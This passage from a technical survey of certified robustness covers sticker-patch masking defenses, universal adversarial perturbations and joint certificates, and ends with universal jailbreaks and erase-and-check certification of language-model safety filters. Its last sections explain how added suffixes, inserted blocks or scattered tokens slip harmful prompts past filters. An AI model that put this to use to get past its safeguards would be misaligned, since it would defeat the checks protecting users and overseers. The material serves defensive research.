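VC_o is at most VC_ao, which is at most the ordinary VC dimension. If H can label 100 images and all their rotations in steps of 1° in every possible way, its VC dimension on these 36,000 images is 36,000, while VC_o and VC_ao are both 100.

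In the most favorable case, some predictor in H is right on every natural image and its entire orbit. To reach error ε, data augmentation then needs on the order of VC_ao/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that doesn't know the group may need on the order of vc(H)/ε, even when VC_ao is at most 5. These bounds concern the error on natural images, with no attacker. The improper learners of the previous section also limit robust risk in this case, but their bound depends on vc(H).

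Augmentation can still be far from optimal, because it uses the orbits of the training images but not those of new ones. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from −200 to 200 except 0, and the group consists of doing nothing and flipping the sign. Each predictor in H labels exactly 100 of the positive numbers 1 and everything else 0. Every predictor labels −7 as 0, so if 7 occurs and its label doesn't depend on its sign, that label must be 0. The same holds for every natural input, so a learner can label them all correctly without any examples. But augmentation is a proper learner, so it has to label 100 positive numbers 1. As in the example with 300 base points, the training data don't show which other inputs will occur. If the natural inputs are 100 positive numbers chosen at random and 50 of them are in the training data, augmentation's expected error is at least a third.

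Here VC_o is 0 and VC_ao is 100. Shao and colleagues prove that, in general, VC_o determines how many examples an optimal learner needs, up to a factor of log(1/δ). Their optimal learner is improper. For each new image, it considers only labelings that are constant within the orbit of that image and within the orbit of each training image.

Augmentation can even be worse than ordinary training if the good predictors in H work only on natural images. In an example from Shao and colleagues, natural photos show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the transformation swaps the background. H contains two rules, both of which look only at the background. One is right on all natural photos and the other is wrong on all of them, so one example is enough to choose between them. After augmentation, every bird appears once on each background with the same label, so each rule is right exactly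 half the time. A learner that can't tell which copies are original then needs a number of examples proportional to the number of different photos.

Keeping track of which examples are original fixes this. On the order of VC_ao/ε examples are then enough if some predictor in H is right on all natural images, and on the order of VC_ao/ε² if none is, again up to logarithmic factors. In the bird example, this restores the rule based on the background, which has no errors on natural photos. That rule's committed risk is 1, because an attacker who swaps every background makes it wrong on every photo.

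## A sticker placed anywhere in an image

A sticker changes only a small part of a photo, but it can change that part completely. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) studies an attacker who controls every pixel inside one square region, can put it anywhere in the image and knows every detail of the defense. Only the region's size is limited. In a color photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a square patch covering about 2% of the pixels is 32 pixels wide. It has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions, and the attacker chooses its 3,072 color values.

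Certificates based on pixel noise are far too weak to cover a sticker. Replacing 3,072 values can move a photo by a Euclidean distance of up to √3,072, or about 55, while Gaussian smoothing with noise of 0.5 can't certify a radius above about 1.9. Checking a grid of all possible sticker contents is also infeasible, but a defender can check a grid of positions. Once the defender hides the part of the photo that contains the sticker, its contents no longer matter.

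A printed sticker is a committed attack. The first patch attack, which Brown and others published in 2017, used one printable patch for many images. Each combination of a sticker's contents and position is one of the affine maps described earlier. Certificates against patches also cover printed stickers, because they allow for a per-input attacker, who may design a new patch and choose a new position for every photo.

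### Masks that hide every possible patch

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so it covers different parts of the photo in turn. A mask is a square that sets all pixels inside it to a fixed value. If a mask hides the whole patch, the masked photo is identical to the masked version of the clean photo, and the attacker has no influence on the classifier's answer. (Defenses that erase parts of a prompt use the same idea.)

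A set of masks is covering if every patch the attacker could use lies entirely inside at least one of them. Masks at one-pixel steps need be no larger than the patch, but there would be 37,249 of them. To use fewer, the defender moves the mask in steps of s pixels and makes it larger. Masks of width m then cover every patch of width up to

p = m − s + 1.

This is because two neighboring masks overlap by m − s pixels. A patch that neither mask fully hides must extend past the right edge of the left mask and the left edge of the right mask. It therefore contains the whole overlap and at least one more pixel on each side, so its width is at least m − s + 2.

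For a patch 32 pixels wide and six masks in each direction, Xiang and colleagues' formulas give steps of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide. The defender has 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the photo.

At least one of the 36 masked photos is free of the patch, but the defender can't tell which. A majority vote doesn't help, because for most patch positions only one mask hides the whole patch, and the attacker may control the answers for the other 35 photos.

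### Double masking and its proof

PatchCleanser solves this with a second round of masks:

1. Run the classifier on each of the 36 photos with one mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and run the classifier again. If all these answers match the one under the first mask alone, return that answer.
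3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from step 1.

Suppose a photo shows a dog, and a patch makes the classifier answer "cat" under 34 masks and "fox" under one. The remaining mask hides the patch, so the classifier answers "dog". Adding a second mask leaves a clean photo of a dog with two gray squares, and the classifier will probably still answer "dog" wherever the second mask is placed. The "fox" mask leaves at least part of the patch visible. When the second mask hides the patch, the answer should change to "dog", so "fox" fails the test.

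The certificate makes this argument exact. If the classifier gives the correct label y on the clean photo under every pair of masks, including pairs of identical masks, then double masking returns y for every patched version of the photo. To prove this, let M be a mask that hides the whole patch.

- If step 1 returns an answer, all masks agree on it. The answer under M is y, so the common answer is y.
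- If step 2 returns an answer, it stayed the same under every second mask. One of these was M, and with M in place the photo is the same as the clean photo under that pair of masks, so the answer is y.
- If step 3 returns an answer, no mask passed the test in step 2. Had y not been the most common answer, M would have been among the masks tested. It would also have passed, because with M in place all the second-round photos are free of the patch and get the answer y. So y was the most common answer.

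The proof holds for any classifier and any patch contents, and it doesn't matter how the attacker found the patch.

### 666 runs for each image

Certifying one image takes 666 runs of the classifier, one for each of the 36 single masks and one for each of the 36 × 35/2 = 630 unordered pairs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same six-by-six grid and also reports 666 runs. In operation, the defense often needs only the 36 single-mask runs, because the classifier usually predicts the same label for a clean image under every mask.

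In results Xiang and colleagues presented in 2022, a vision transformer with this defense classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet photos correctly, and 62.1% were certified against a patch covering 2% of the image. Without the defense, the same network classified 84.8% of clean photos correctly. The best earlier method had certified 26.0%, with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. It used networks whose internal features each depend on a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them, but such networks also miss much of the context. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several correct labels.

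Certification requires the correct label, so developers can run it on a labelled test set but not on a new photo. They therefore can't tell from the 62.1% which photos the defended model will classify correctly after deployment.

More masks allow each mask to be smaller, which makes the masked photos easier to recognize but takes more computation. With 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues' defense took about 0.67 seconds per photo on one graphics processor. A setting with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of photos.

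### Traffic signs

A mask can hide the part of an image that determines its label. Saxena and colleagues tested this on 2,000 photos of German traffic signs from 43 classes, with patches that cover 2.4% of the pixels. They certified 1.7% of the photos with a small network and 4.8% with a larger one, ResNet-50, when neither network had special training. Yet both networks classified at least 97.9% of the clean photos correctly.

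In the small network, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of the photos, while each of the four masks over the center caused errors on 50% to 59%. Once a mask hides the digits, speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same. A photo is certified only if all 666 answers are correct, and the small network didn't meet that requirement on any of the 651 speed-limit photos.

Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on photos with random pairs of the defense's masks, choosing masks near the center more often. They didn't change the defense, so the proof still applies. Certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5% for the small network and from 4.8% to 60.0% for ResNet-50. Clean accuracy with the defense fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

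The size of the gain depends partly on the comparison. Xiang and colleagues' default training blacks out two random squares in each photo, whereas the traffic-sign baselines were trained without masked images. The traffic-sign study therefore shows that training on masked images matters a great deal for signs, but not how much better its own training method is than random squares. On ImageNet, a similar method by Saha and others reached 64.9% in 2023, not far above the original 62.1%.

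The study also included real attacks, with a separate patch for each photo. With double masking, ResNet-50 classified 74.6% of the attacked photos correctly before the new training and 85.7% after it. The ordinarily trained network scored 76.6% without double masking, so the defense made it slightly worse. The attack targeted the undefended network and used one random position per photo, so an attack on the defense might succeed more often. For the retrained ResNet-50 with double masking, the true robust accuracy on these photos lies between 60.0% and 85.7%.

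### Recovering the answer or detecting the attack

Double masking recovers the right answer from an attacked photo. A defender who only wants to detect the attack can run the classifier on the unmasked photo and under each single mask, and raise an alarm if any two answers differ. If the classifier is right on the clean photo under every single mask, this rule catches every patch that causes a wrong answer, because the classifier still gives the correct label under the mask that hides the patch. The check takes 36 runs, compared with 666 for double masking.

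Correct answers under single masks can't guarantee recovery, whatever rule the defender uses to combine them. Suppose each sign shows its class twice, in two small symbols far apart, so that a class A sign shows AA and a class B sign shows BB. A classifier that reads whichever symbol is visible gets both signs right under every single mask. But a patch over the right-hand symbol can turn AA into AB, and a patch over the left-hand symbol can turn BB into AB. The two attacked photos are identical, so every defense gets at least one of them wrong. The 2ε in Pydi and Jog's formula also arises because an adversary can turn inputs from two classes into the same input.

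A detector handles this case by raising an alarm at AB, but an attacker can then trigger alarms at will and stop the system from answering. Xiang and colleagues point out that this is a problem for a fully autonomous car, which has no human driver to take over.

Detectors also raise false alarms. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, report that the single-mask rule certified 69.3% of ImageNet photos against a 2% patch but raised an alarm on 16.0% of the clean photos that the classifier got right. Their own method, HiCert, also warns when the classifier has low confidence under any mask. This lets it certify photos that the classifier gets wrong under some masks, provided the classifier's confidence is low each time. If one of those masks covers an attacker's patch, the classifier gives the same low-confidence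 answer as it would without the patch, which sets off the alarm.

With a confidence threshold of 0.8, HiCert certified 82.0% of the photos, almost all of the 82.5% that the classifier got right. But the false alarm rate rose to 48.6%. At a threshold of 1, the detector would warn about every photo and certify them all, so a certified detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

### CertMask's coverage rule

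*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks but requires several of them to hide each possible patch. In its main ImageNet test, every patch position lies inside six masks. If the predictions for all the masked images agree, the defense returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly six times, it returns that label, and otherwise it returns the most common one. The defense looks for a count of six because the six images with the patch hidden should produce exactly six votes for the correct label.

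Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% against a 2% patch and a clean accuracy of 84.5%. Their theorems prove only that the masks cover each position often enough, not that the vote returns the right label. An attacker may be able to influence every photo in which the patch is still visible. If one of those also produces the correct label, that label gets seven votes, and a wrong label with more votes wins. The signs with two symbols show that no other voting rule would guarantee the right label as long as certification uses only single masks. The 75.5% is therefore more comparable to the detection rates than to PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

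It is also uncertain whether CertMask saves computation, because it needs more masks than double masking does. Lyu and colleagues emphasize that CertMask's number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, while in double masking it can grow with the square. But for masks 48 pixels wide and patches 32 pixels wide, their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's maximum of 666 runs.

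### Photos that already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate starts from a clean photo with a known label, but a deployed system receives unlabeled photos, some of which may already contain a patch. The system could use the classifier's answer on the unmasked photo as the label and check whether every pair of masks gives the same answer. This check never certifies a successfully attacked version of a certified photo, because the classifier mislabels the unmasked photo but labels it correctly when a mask covers the patch.

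*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with up to four masks. Given an attacked photo, the method looks for one mask after which adding any three more does not change the answer. The paper proves that the defense then gives the same answer on every photo that differs from this one by a single patch. The clean original is one of those photos, so the answer on the attacked photo must match the answer on the original. That answer is still wrong if the defense misclassifies the original.

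Developers can also check in advance which photos will keep their certificate under attack. If the classifier is right on a clean photo under every set of up to four masks, then every version with one patch passes the test, because one mask hides the patch and three remain. Thirty-six masks give 66,711 such sets, about a hundred times as many as in double masking. A grid of nine masks gives only 255 sets, but each mask would have to be 96 pixels wide to cover a 32-pixel patch.

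Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on 500 ImageNet photos attacked with patches 16 or 32 pixels wide. Of the attacked photos that fooled the underlying classifier, MRCert returned the right answer with a certificate for 35.1% with the smaller patch and 24.8% with the larger. *PatchCURE* (2023), a more efficient version of double masking that can also mask a network's internal features, certified none of them.

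Because of its stronger guarantee, MRCert can certify fewer clean photos. For 32-pixel patches, it certified 39.5% of clean ImageNet photos, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. Only 15.6% of the clean photos passed the four-mask check that protects every patched version. A competing method based on smoothing can also certify attacked photos, but it classified only 71.4% of clean photos correctly, compared with 81.3% for MRCert.

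MRCert assumes that each photo is either clean or contains one patch. If a photo contains two, it differs from the clean original by more than one patch, and MRCert may certify an answer that the attacker chose.

### Larger, longer or more patches than expected

All these guarantees depend on the defender's assumption about the patch. In the example with 36 masks, if the patch is 33 pixels wide instead of 32, no mask fully covers it at about 4% of its positions. The proof no longer holds at those positions, and the attacker can choose one of them. The attack might still fail, because the part that remains visible may be only one pixel wide.

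A defender can safely overestimate the patch's size, but doing so requires larger masks. With 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet photos against patches 64 pixels wide and 20.5% against patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the photo. Accuracy on photos without patches stayed above 80%.

The sticker's outline doesn't matter if it fits inside the assumed square. A strip two pixels high across the whole photo doesn't fit, although it covers less than 1% of the pixels. Xiang and colleagues handle all rectangles that cover up to 1% of the image by using masks for six shapes, from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5. For example, a strip 10 pixels high can be at most 50 pixels wide, so it fits inside their 12 by 83 shape.

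Two patches need masks in pairs, and the classifier has to be right under every set of four masks. This is the same condition that MRCert uses to protect photos with one patch. Xiang and colleagues measured the cost of these stronger attackers on 500 random ImageNet photos:

| What the attacker may use | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square with 1% of the pixels | 68.2% |
| Any rectangle with up to 1% | 49.8% |
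| One square with 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares with 1% each | 45.8% |

Two small patches are much harder to defend against than one patch with the same total area, because they can be too far apart for one mask of moderate size to cover both.

### Light, distance and viewing angle

A printed sticker looks different in every photo because its colors change with the light and its outline changes with the angle. Changes inside the patch don't affect a masking certificate, which allows any contents there. But light and angle also change the rest of the photo, and the certificate covers only one clean photo and its patched versions. A photo of the same sign at dusk or from the side is a different clean photo, and the classifier may be wrong under some pair of masks on it even if it was right under every pair on the first. A sticker can also cast a shadow or a reflection outside its own outline,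 where the proof allows no change.

The assumed sticker size in pixels depends on the camera's distance. If a camera moves twice as close, a sticker 32 pixels wide in the photo becomes 64 pixels wide, and Xiang and colleagues' certified accuracy falls from 62.1% to 46.1%. Distance matters less for traffic signs if software first crops each sign and scales it to a fixed size.

These conditions also make real attacks harder. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that a sticker is fixed once placed, but its effect depends on the camera's path, the distance and the surroundings. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a 2025 evaluation of defenses for systems that locate objects in images, tested 30 patches under varying light, distance and angle. The detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 meters, and the attacks also weakened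 in brighter light. The worst case in a certificate is therefore probably worse than what most printed stickers achieve, though these tests can't rule out a more effective sticker.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts double masking to models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Because the robot's view changes during a task, the defense runs each time the robot plans its next movements. It looks for a mask under which the plan changes only slightly when any second mask is added, since requiring identical movements would be too strict. One of the second masks hides the patch, so the robot's actual plan is close to one that the attacker couldn't influence. The allowed difference is set using runs without an attack.

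This guarantee holds whatever the sticker shows and however it is distorted, as long as its visible area stays within the size limit in every camera image. It covers only the robot's movements. Guaranteeing that the task succeeds requires the further assumption that movements this close to those the robot would make without an attack always complete the task.

In August 2026, Lu and colleagues reported an experiment in which a real robot arm picked up objects and put them down. The arm succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with both the patch and the defense. In three of those six successes, every plan passed the test. With only ten trials per condition, the improvement from four to six could be due to chance.

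## One perturbation that works on most inputs

A universal perturbation is the noise attack T(x) = x + v, with the same pattern v for every image. Unlike a sticker, it changes every pixel slightly, so masks don't help against it.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found such patterns for six image classifiers, some among the best of their time. They let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can barely see. For each network, they computed one pattern from 10,000 ImageNet training photos and added it to 50,000 other photos. They then measured the fooling rate, which is the share of those photos whose predicted label changed.

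| Network | Fooling rate on the 10,000 photos | Fooling rate on new photos |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

A fooling rate can differ from an error rate because it also counts changes to predictions that were already wrong. If a network misclassifies 25% of unaltered photos and a pattern changes its predictions on 84%, at least 59% of the photos go from right to wrong, so the committed risk is at least that high.

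Random noise is far less harmful than a universal perturbation of the same size. One test on CaffeNet limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to about 4% of an average photo's. The universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of new photos, while random noise of the same length fooled it on only 10%.

The attacker also needs little data. A pattern computed from just 500 photos, too few to include one from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photos. Patterns also transferred between networks. The pattern computed for VGG-19 fooled the other five networks on 54% to 74% of photos, and the one for GoogLeNet fooled them on 39% to 46%. An attacker with white-box access to one network can therefore often fool another without access to its internals.

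Retraining on the patterns helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on a mixture of clean photos and photos with one of ten universal perturbations added. A new pattern computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of photos, compared with 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement. As with the map T_h earlier, the worst transformation depends on the predictor, so retraining against some patterns leaves the network vulnerable to others.

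### Shared directions in the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the surface where a classifier's predicted label changes. For each photo x, let r(x) be the shortest vector from x to this surface, which it meets at a right angle. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the vectors r(x) lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have. A random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind fooled the classifier on 38% of new photos. If the boundaries near different photos faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise with the same effect.

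*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turns this observation into a theorem and proves a second about curved boundaries. Both assume that every photo is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, which simplifies the formulas.

The first theorem assumes that the boundaries are locally flat and that all the vectors r(x) lie in a subspace of m dimensions. For any δ, there is then a vector v of length at most √(e·m)/δ such that, for all but a share δ of photos, either adding v or subtracting it changes the label. The proof has three steps:

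1. Draw v at random from the vectors of this length in the subspace. For a given photo, v or −v crosses the boundary if the component of v along r(x) is at least 1 in absolute value. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ, because in m dimensions the component is typically about 1/√m of the length.
2. Averaged over both the photos and the choice of v, the success rate is therefore at least 1 − δ.
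3. At least one v must do as well as this average.

With m = 100 and δ = 10%, the length is about 165. If the vectors r(x) filled all 150,528 dimensions of a 224-by-224-pixel color photo, the formula would give a length 39 times as large.

However, an attacker who can choose between v and −v for each photo has not fully committed to one perturbation. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes, photos of one class need a push in one direction and photos of the other need the opposite push. Choosing between v and −v therefore fools the classifier on every photo, while using only one of them fools it on half. The theorem also doesn't explain why the perturbations for deep networks are so small. The subspace for these networks typically has more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound on the perturbation's length large.

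Curvature removes the need to choose the sign of v. Suppose that, in the plane containing r(x) and v, the region with the original label is a disc of radius 50, and the photo is 1 from its edge. A step perpendicular to r(x), which would never cross a flat boundary, leaves the disc after a distance of √(50² − 49²), or about 9.9, whether the attacker adds v or subtracts it. If the boundaries near most photos curve like this disc's edge along the same directions, a single vector can fool the classifier on most of them.

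The second theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for almost every photo, the boundary has a curvature of at least κ along all but a share β of the directions. Some vector of length at most

√(2·ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

then changes the label of all but a share δ + β of photos. The disc above corresponds to κ = 0.01. With m = 100 and δ = 10%, the length is about 34. The second term, 10, is close to the sideways step of 9.9, while the first allows for photos where v points partly away from the nearest boundary.

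Using 100 photos and a small CIFAR-10 network, the 2017 paper found directions, shared across photos, in which the network's decision boundary curves. Random vectors from the subspace these directions span fooled the network on nearly 85% of new photos. The boundary was almost flat along random directions in the whole image space. Two different networks shared some of the curved directions, which may explain why perturbations transfer. The subspace also contains many different harmful vectors, so it is not surprising that retraining on ten of them achieved little.

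The theorem proves that universal perturbations exist if the boundary has this shape. The evidence that real networks meet this condition is weaker than the theorem requires. The experiment measured curvature averaged over directions, while the theorem requires curvature along most directions for almost every photo.

### Two images that no single shift can spoil

Certificates that cover one image at a time remain valid against universal perturbations, since committed risk never exceeds robust risk. But they can greatly overestimate the committed risk.

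Suppose the attacker must shift two images by the same number v, which can be anything from −2 to 2. The classifier gets image A wrong if v is at least 1 and image B wrong if v is at most −1. Robust risk is 100% because each image has a harmful shift, but committed risk is 50% because no single shift harms both. A verifier that checks the images separately can't certify either one, so it can guarantee only 0% accuracy, even though accuracy is at least 50% under every shift. More computation wouldn't help this verifier, because each image does have a harmful shift.

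### Certifying many images together

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) developed a certificate that accounts for the shared perturbation. It uses margins, each of which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong one. The network classifies an image correctly if all the image's margins are positive.

1. For every image and every wrong class, a verifier computes a linear function a·v + b that is never larger than the margin, for any v whose entries are at most ε in absolute value.
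2. An ordinary verifier would now take the lowest value of each function separately, which is b minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. The joint method instead keeps v as a variable that all images share.
3. An integer program searches for the v that leaves the fewest images with only positive lower bounds. That number of correct answers is guaranteed under every allowed perturbation.

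In the example, the margins are 1 − v for image A and 1 + v for image B. Each can fall as low as −1, but they always add up to 2, so at least one is positive for every v. The program therefore guarantees one correct answer out of two.

Finding the exact worst case is computationally hard even for one image and a small network. The linear bounds avoid this difficulty but are less precise. With 100 images and 10 classes, the integer program has 1,000 yes-or-no variables regardless of the network's size, while an exact formulation would also need variables for the neurons.

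Zeng and colleagues tested the method on groups of 100 images. For a network with about 166,000 parameters that classifies MNIST digits, it guaranteed 52.0% accuracy under any shared change of up to 8/255 per pixel. Certifying the images separately guaranteed 40.7%. After adversarial training, the figures for changes of up to 32/255 were 67.0% and 54.3%. For a network with about two million parameters and ordinary training, neither method guaranteed any accuracy at 8/255.

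These figures may be far below the true accuracy. At 16/255, the joint certificate for one adversarially trained network guaranteed only 30.7% accuracy, but the network was still 98.8% accurate under the strongest of three attacks. When Zeng and colleagues trained the same architecture with a method that directly tightens the bounds, the certified accuracy rose to 95.7% and the accuracy under attack was 98.6%. The first certificate was probably low mainly because its bounds were loose, although a better attack could also have narrowed the gap.

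The certificate depends only on the finished network, so it also covers backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker trains a model to respond to by tampering with its training data. This helps only if the pattern is faint, because no certificate of this kind can cover large changes, and many backdoor patterns change some pixels by the full range between black and white.

### Tighter bounds from several images at once

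Zeng and colleagues compute the linear bounds for each image separately and account for the shared perturbation only afterwards. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, choose the bounds for several images together. Verifiers that reason jointly in this way are called relational.

Many networks apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), to their internal values. When z can be positive or negative, a verifier bounds the function above and below with straight lines. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, so the verifier must choose a slope for each such ReLU. The best slope depends on the property being verified.

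To show that no v spoils all n images in a group, Banerjee and Singh give the images weights λ₁, …, λₙ that add up to 1. If image i has the linear bound aᵢ·v + bᵢ, the weighted average of the bounds is at least

G = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε·Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢaᵢⱼ|,

where j runs over the pixel values. If G is positive, the bounds can't all be negative at once, so at least one image keeps its correct label under every perturbation. The system, called RACoon, adjusts the weights and all the slopes to make G as large as possible. In the two-image example, a is −1 for image A and +1 for image B. With weights of ½ these cancel, and G is 1. With all the weight on one image, G is 1 − 2 = −1.

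RACoon first removes every image that it can certify individually, which doesn't weaken the result. It then adjusts the bounds for up to 56 small groups chosen from the six images that came closest to being certified, and passes all the bounds to an integer program like that of Zeng and colleagues. The table shows the average guaranteed accuracy for groups of 20 MNIST or 10 CIFAR-10 images, with changes measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

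| Dataset and network size | Largest change | Images certified separately | Zeng and colleagues' method | RACoon | RACoon's time per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80,000 parameters | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% | 2.7 s |
| MNIST, 1.8 million | 0.20 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 7.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 60,000 | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% | 6.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2.2 million | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% | 6.1 s |
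| CIFAR-10, 2.5 million | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 11.9 s |

All five networks were trained to be easier to certify. Zeng and colleagues' method was faster, at about 1 to 3.5 seconds per group.

Part of the improvement comes from adjusting the slopes for each image separately. When Banerjee and Singh did this for the smallest CIFAR-10 network, the guarantee rose from 17% to 29%. Considering the images together added the remaining 10 points. For the network with 2.2 million parameters, separate adjustment accounted for 17 of the 25 points gained.

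Splitting a problem into cases can tighten the bounds further. A ReLU is exactly linear on positive inputs and on negative inputs, so a verifier that treats the two cases separately doesn't need to approximate it. In *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) combine this approach, known as branch and bound, with joint adjustment of the bounds, and report substantially more precise results than earlier verifiers.

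Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on the difference between a neuron's values in two runs of the network, instead of on the neuron's value in one run. In their tests on 817 problems, this worked better than splitting on individual neurons. But they tested global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs give similar outputs. Two photos with the same universal perturbation can still be completely different, so the advantage may not carry over to universal perturbations.

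Another option is to train the network against an attacker who must use one perturbation for all inputs. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* notes that existing certified training guards against a separate perturbation for each input, which lowers accuracy on clean images more than is necessary to defend against a universal attacker. Its method, designed for shared perturbations, achieved higher clean accuracy.

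Neither Zeng and colleagues' method nor RACoon scales to networks trained on ImageNet, so neither can certify the kind of network that the 2016 attacks fooled.

### From a sample to new images

A joint certificate covers only the images in the group. Zeng and colleagues also prove how much of it carries over to new images from the same distribution. If the certificate guarantees an accuracy of c on n randomly drawn images, then with probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw, accuracy on new images is at least c − t under every allowed perturbation. The correction t solves

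(1 + 4t)·ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n)·ln(1/ξ).

At 90% confidence, t is about 28 percentage points for 20 images, 11 for 100 and 3.5 for 1,000. In one test with 1,000 MNIST images, the guaranteed accuracy on new images was 84.73%.

The correction doesn't depend on the number of pixels or possible perturbations. Let v* be the perturbation that does the most damage on the whole distribution. It depends on the distribution and the network but not on the sample, so an ordinary bound for a single average applies. With the stated confidence, certified accuracy under v* is at most t higher on the sample than on new images. Certified accuracy on the sample is at least c under every perturbation, including v*, so accuracy on new images under v* is at least c − t. Every other perturbation does no more damage than v*, so the same bound holds for all of them. The argument requires that the sample images were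 not used to train the network.

Small groups give weak guarantees for new images. For a small MNIST network, RACoon guaranteed 89.0% on groups of 20, but only 61.5% on new images. With groups of 50, the guarantee for new images rose to 69.8%. But larger groups make the integer program slower to solve. For 25 CIFAR-10 images, Zeng and colleagues' method took up to 92 seconds and RACoon took up to 25 seconds.

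The perturbation v may work on the sample an attacker used to compute it but fail on other images. Because the attacker chooses v after seeing the sample, guaranteeing that it works on new images requires the uniform convergence theorem used earlier for learning. The theorem shows that success on a large enough sample carries over to new images.

The theorem's guarantee requires far more images than the attack needed in practice. If each of the 150,528 pixel values can change by a whole number from −10 to 10, a simple counting bound requires about 23 million photos to ensure that the fooling rates on the sample and on new photos differ by at most 10 percentage points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 photos, and the rates differed by less than 2 points. They suggest that the small subspace of shared directions explains this, since it leaves the attacker with far fewer effective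 choices than the full set of pixel values would.

### Universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many such requests, and AI laboratories test their safeguards against such methods. The method is a committed attack T that turns each request x into an altered prompt T(x), and its success rate is the share of requests that the model answers. Testers have to compare each answer with the original request, since rewording may violate label preservation.

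Failing to find a universal jailbreak in a test doesn't prove that none exists or that individual requests are safe. As in the earlier table of three inputs and three transformations, every method may fail on most requests even though each request has a method that works. An attacker who needs only one answer can use the method that works for that request. The absence of a universal jailbreak is more reassuring when an attacker needs answers to many related questions and would have to find a new method for each.

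A method tuned on a short list of requests may do worse on others. For suffixes of 20 tokens, a counting bound requires about 11,000 requests to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no suffix's success rate on the list exceeds its rate on new requests by more than 10 points. If a suffix is fixed before testing, about 150 new requests from the same source give the same assurance for that suffix.

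## Text added to a prompt or planted in its sources

An attacker who only adds text to a prompt leaves the original words in place, so a defender who deletes the right tokens recovers the original prompt, whatever the added text was. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used this fact in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* to build a certificate for a safety filter that checks prompts before a language model answers them. The certificate covers attackers who want a harmful request to pass as harmless.

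### Three classes of added text

Let x be a prompt, and suppose the attacker may add at most d tokens. Kumar and colleagues consider three transformation classes:

- **Suffix:** the added string s goes at the end, so T(x) = "x followed by s".
- **Inserted block:** s goes anywhere in one piece, so T(x) = "x₁ followed by s followed by x₂", where x₁ and x₂ are the two parts of x.
- **Scattered tokens:** each added token can go anywhere in the prompt.

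A suffix is a block of tokens inserted at the end of the prompt. Inserting a block is a special case of scattering tokens through the prompt, in which the added tokens are all adjacent. For a 10-token prompt and 20 added tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes. Compared with that number, there are 11 times as many inserted blocks and up to 30 million times as many ways to scatter the tokens.

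### Erase-and-check

The defense, called erase-and-check, works as follows:

1. Run the safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete each piece that could be the attacker's addition, one piece at a time, and run the filter on what remains. For suffixes, this means deleting the last token, then the last two, and so on up to the last d. For inserted blocks, it means deleting every run of up to d neighboring tokens, and for scattered tokens, every set of up to d tokens.
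3. Flag the prompt as harmful if the filter flags the whole prompt or any remainder.

If the attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt x, one of the deletions removes exactly those tokens and leaves x. Erase-and-check therefore flags the altered prompt if the filter flags x.

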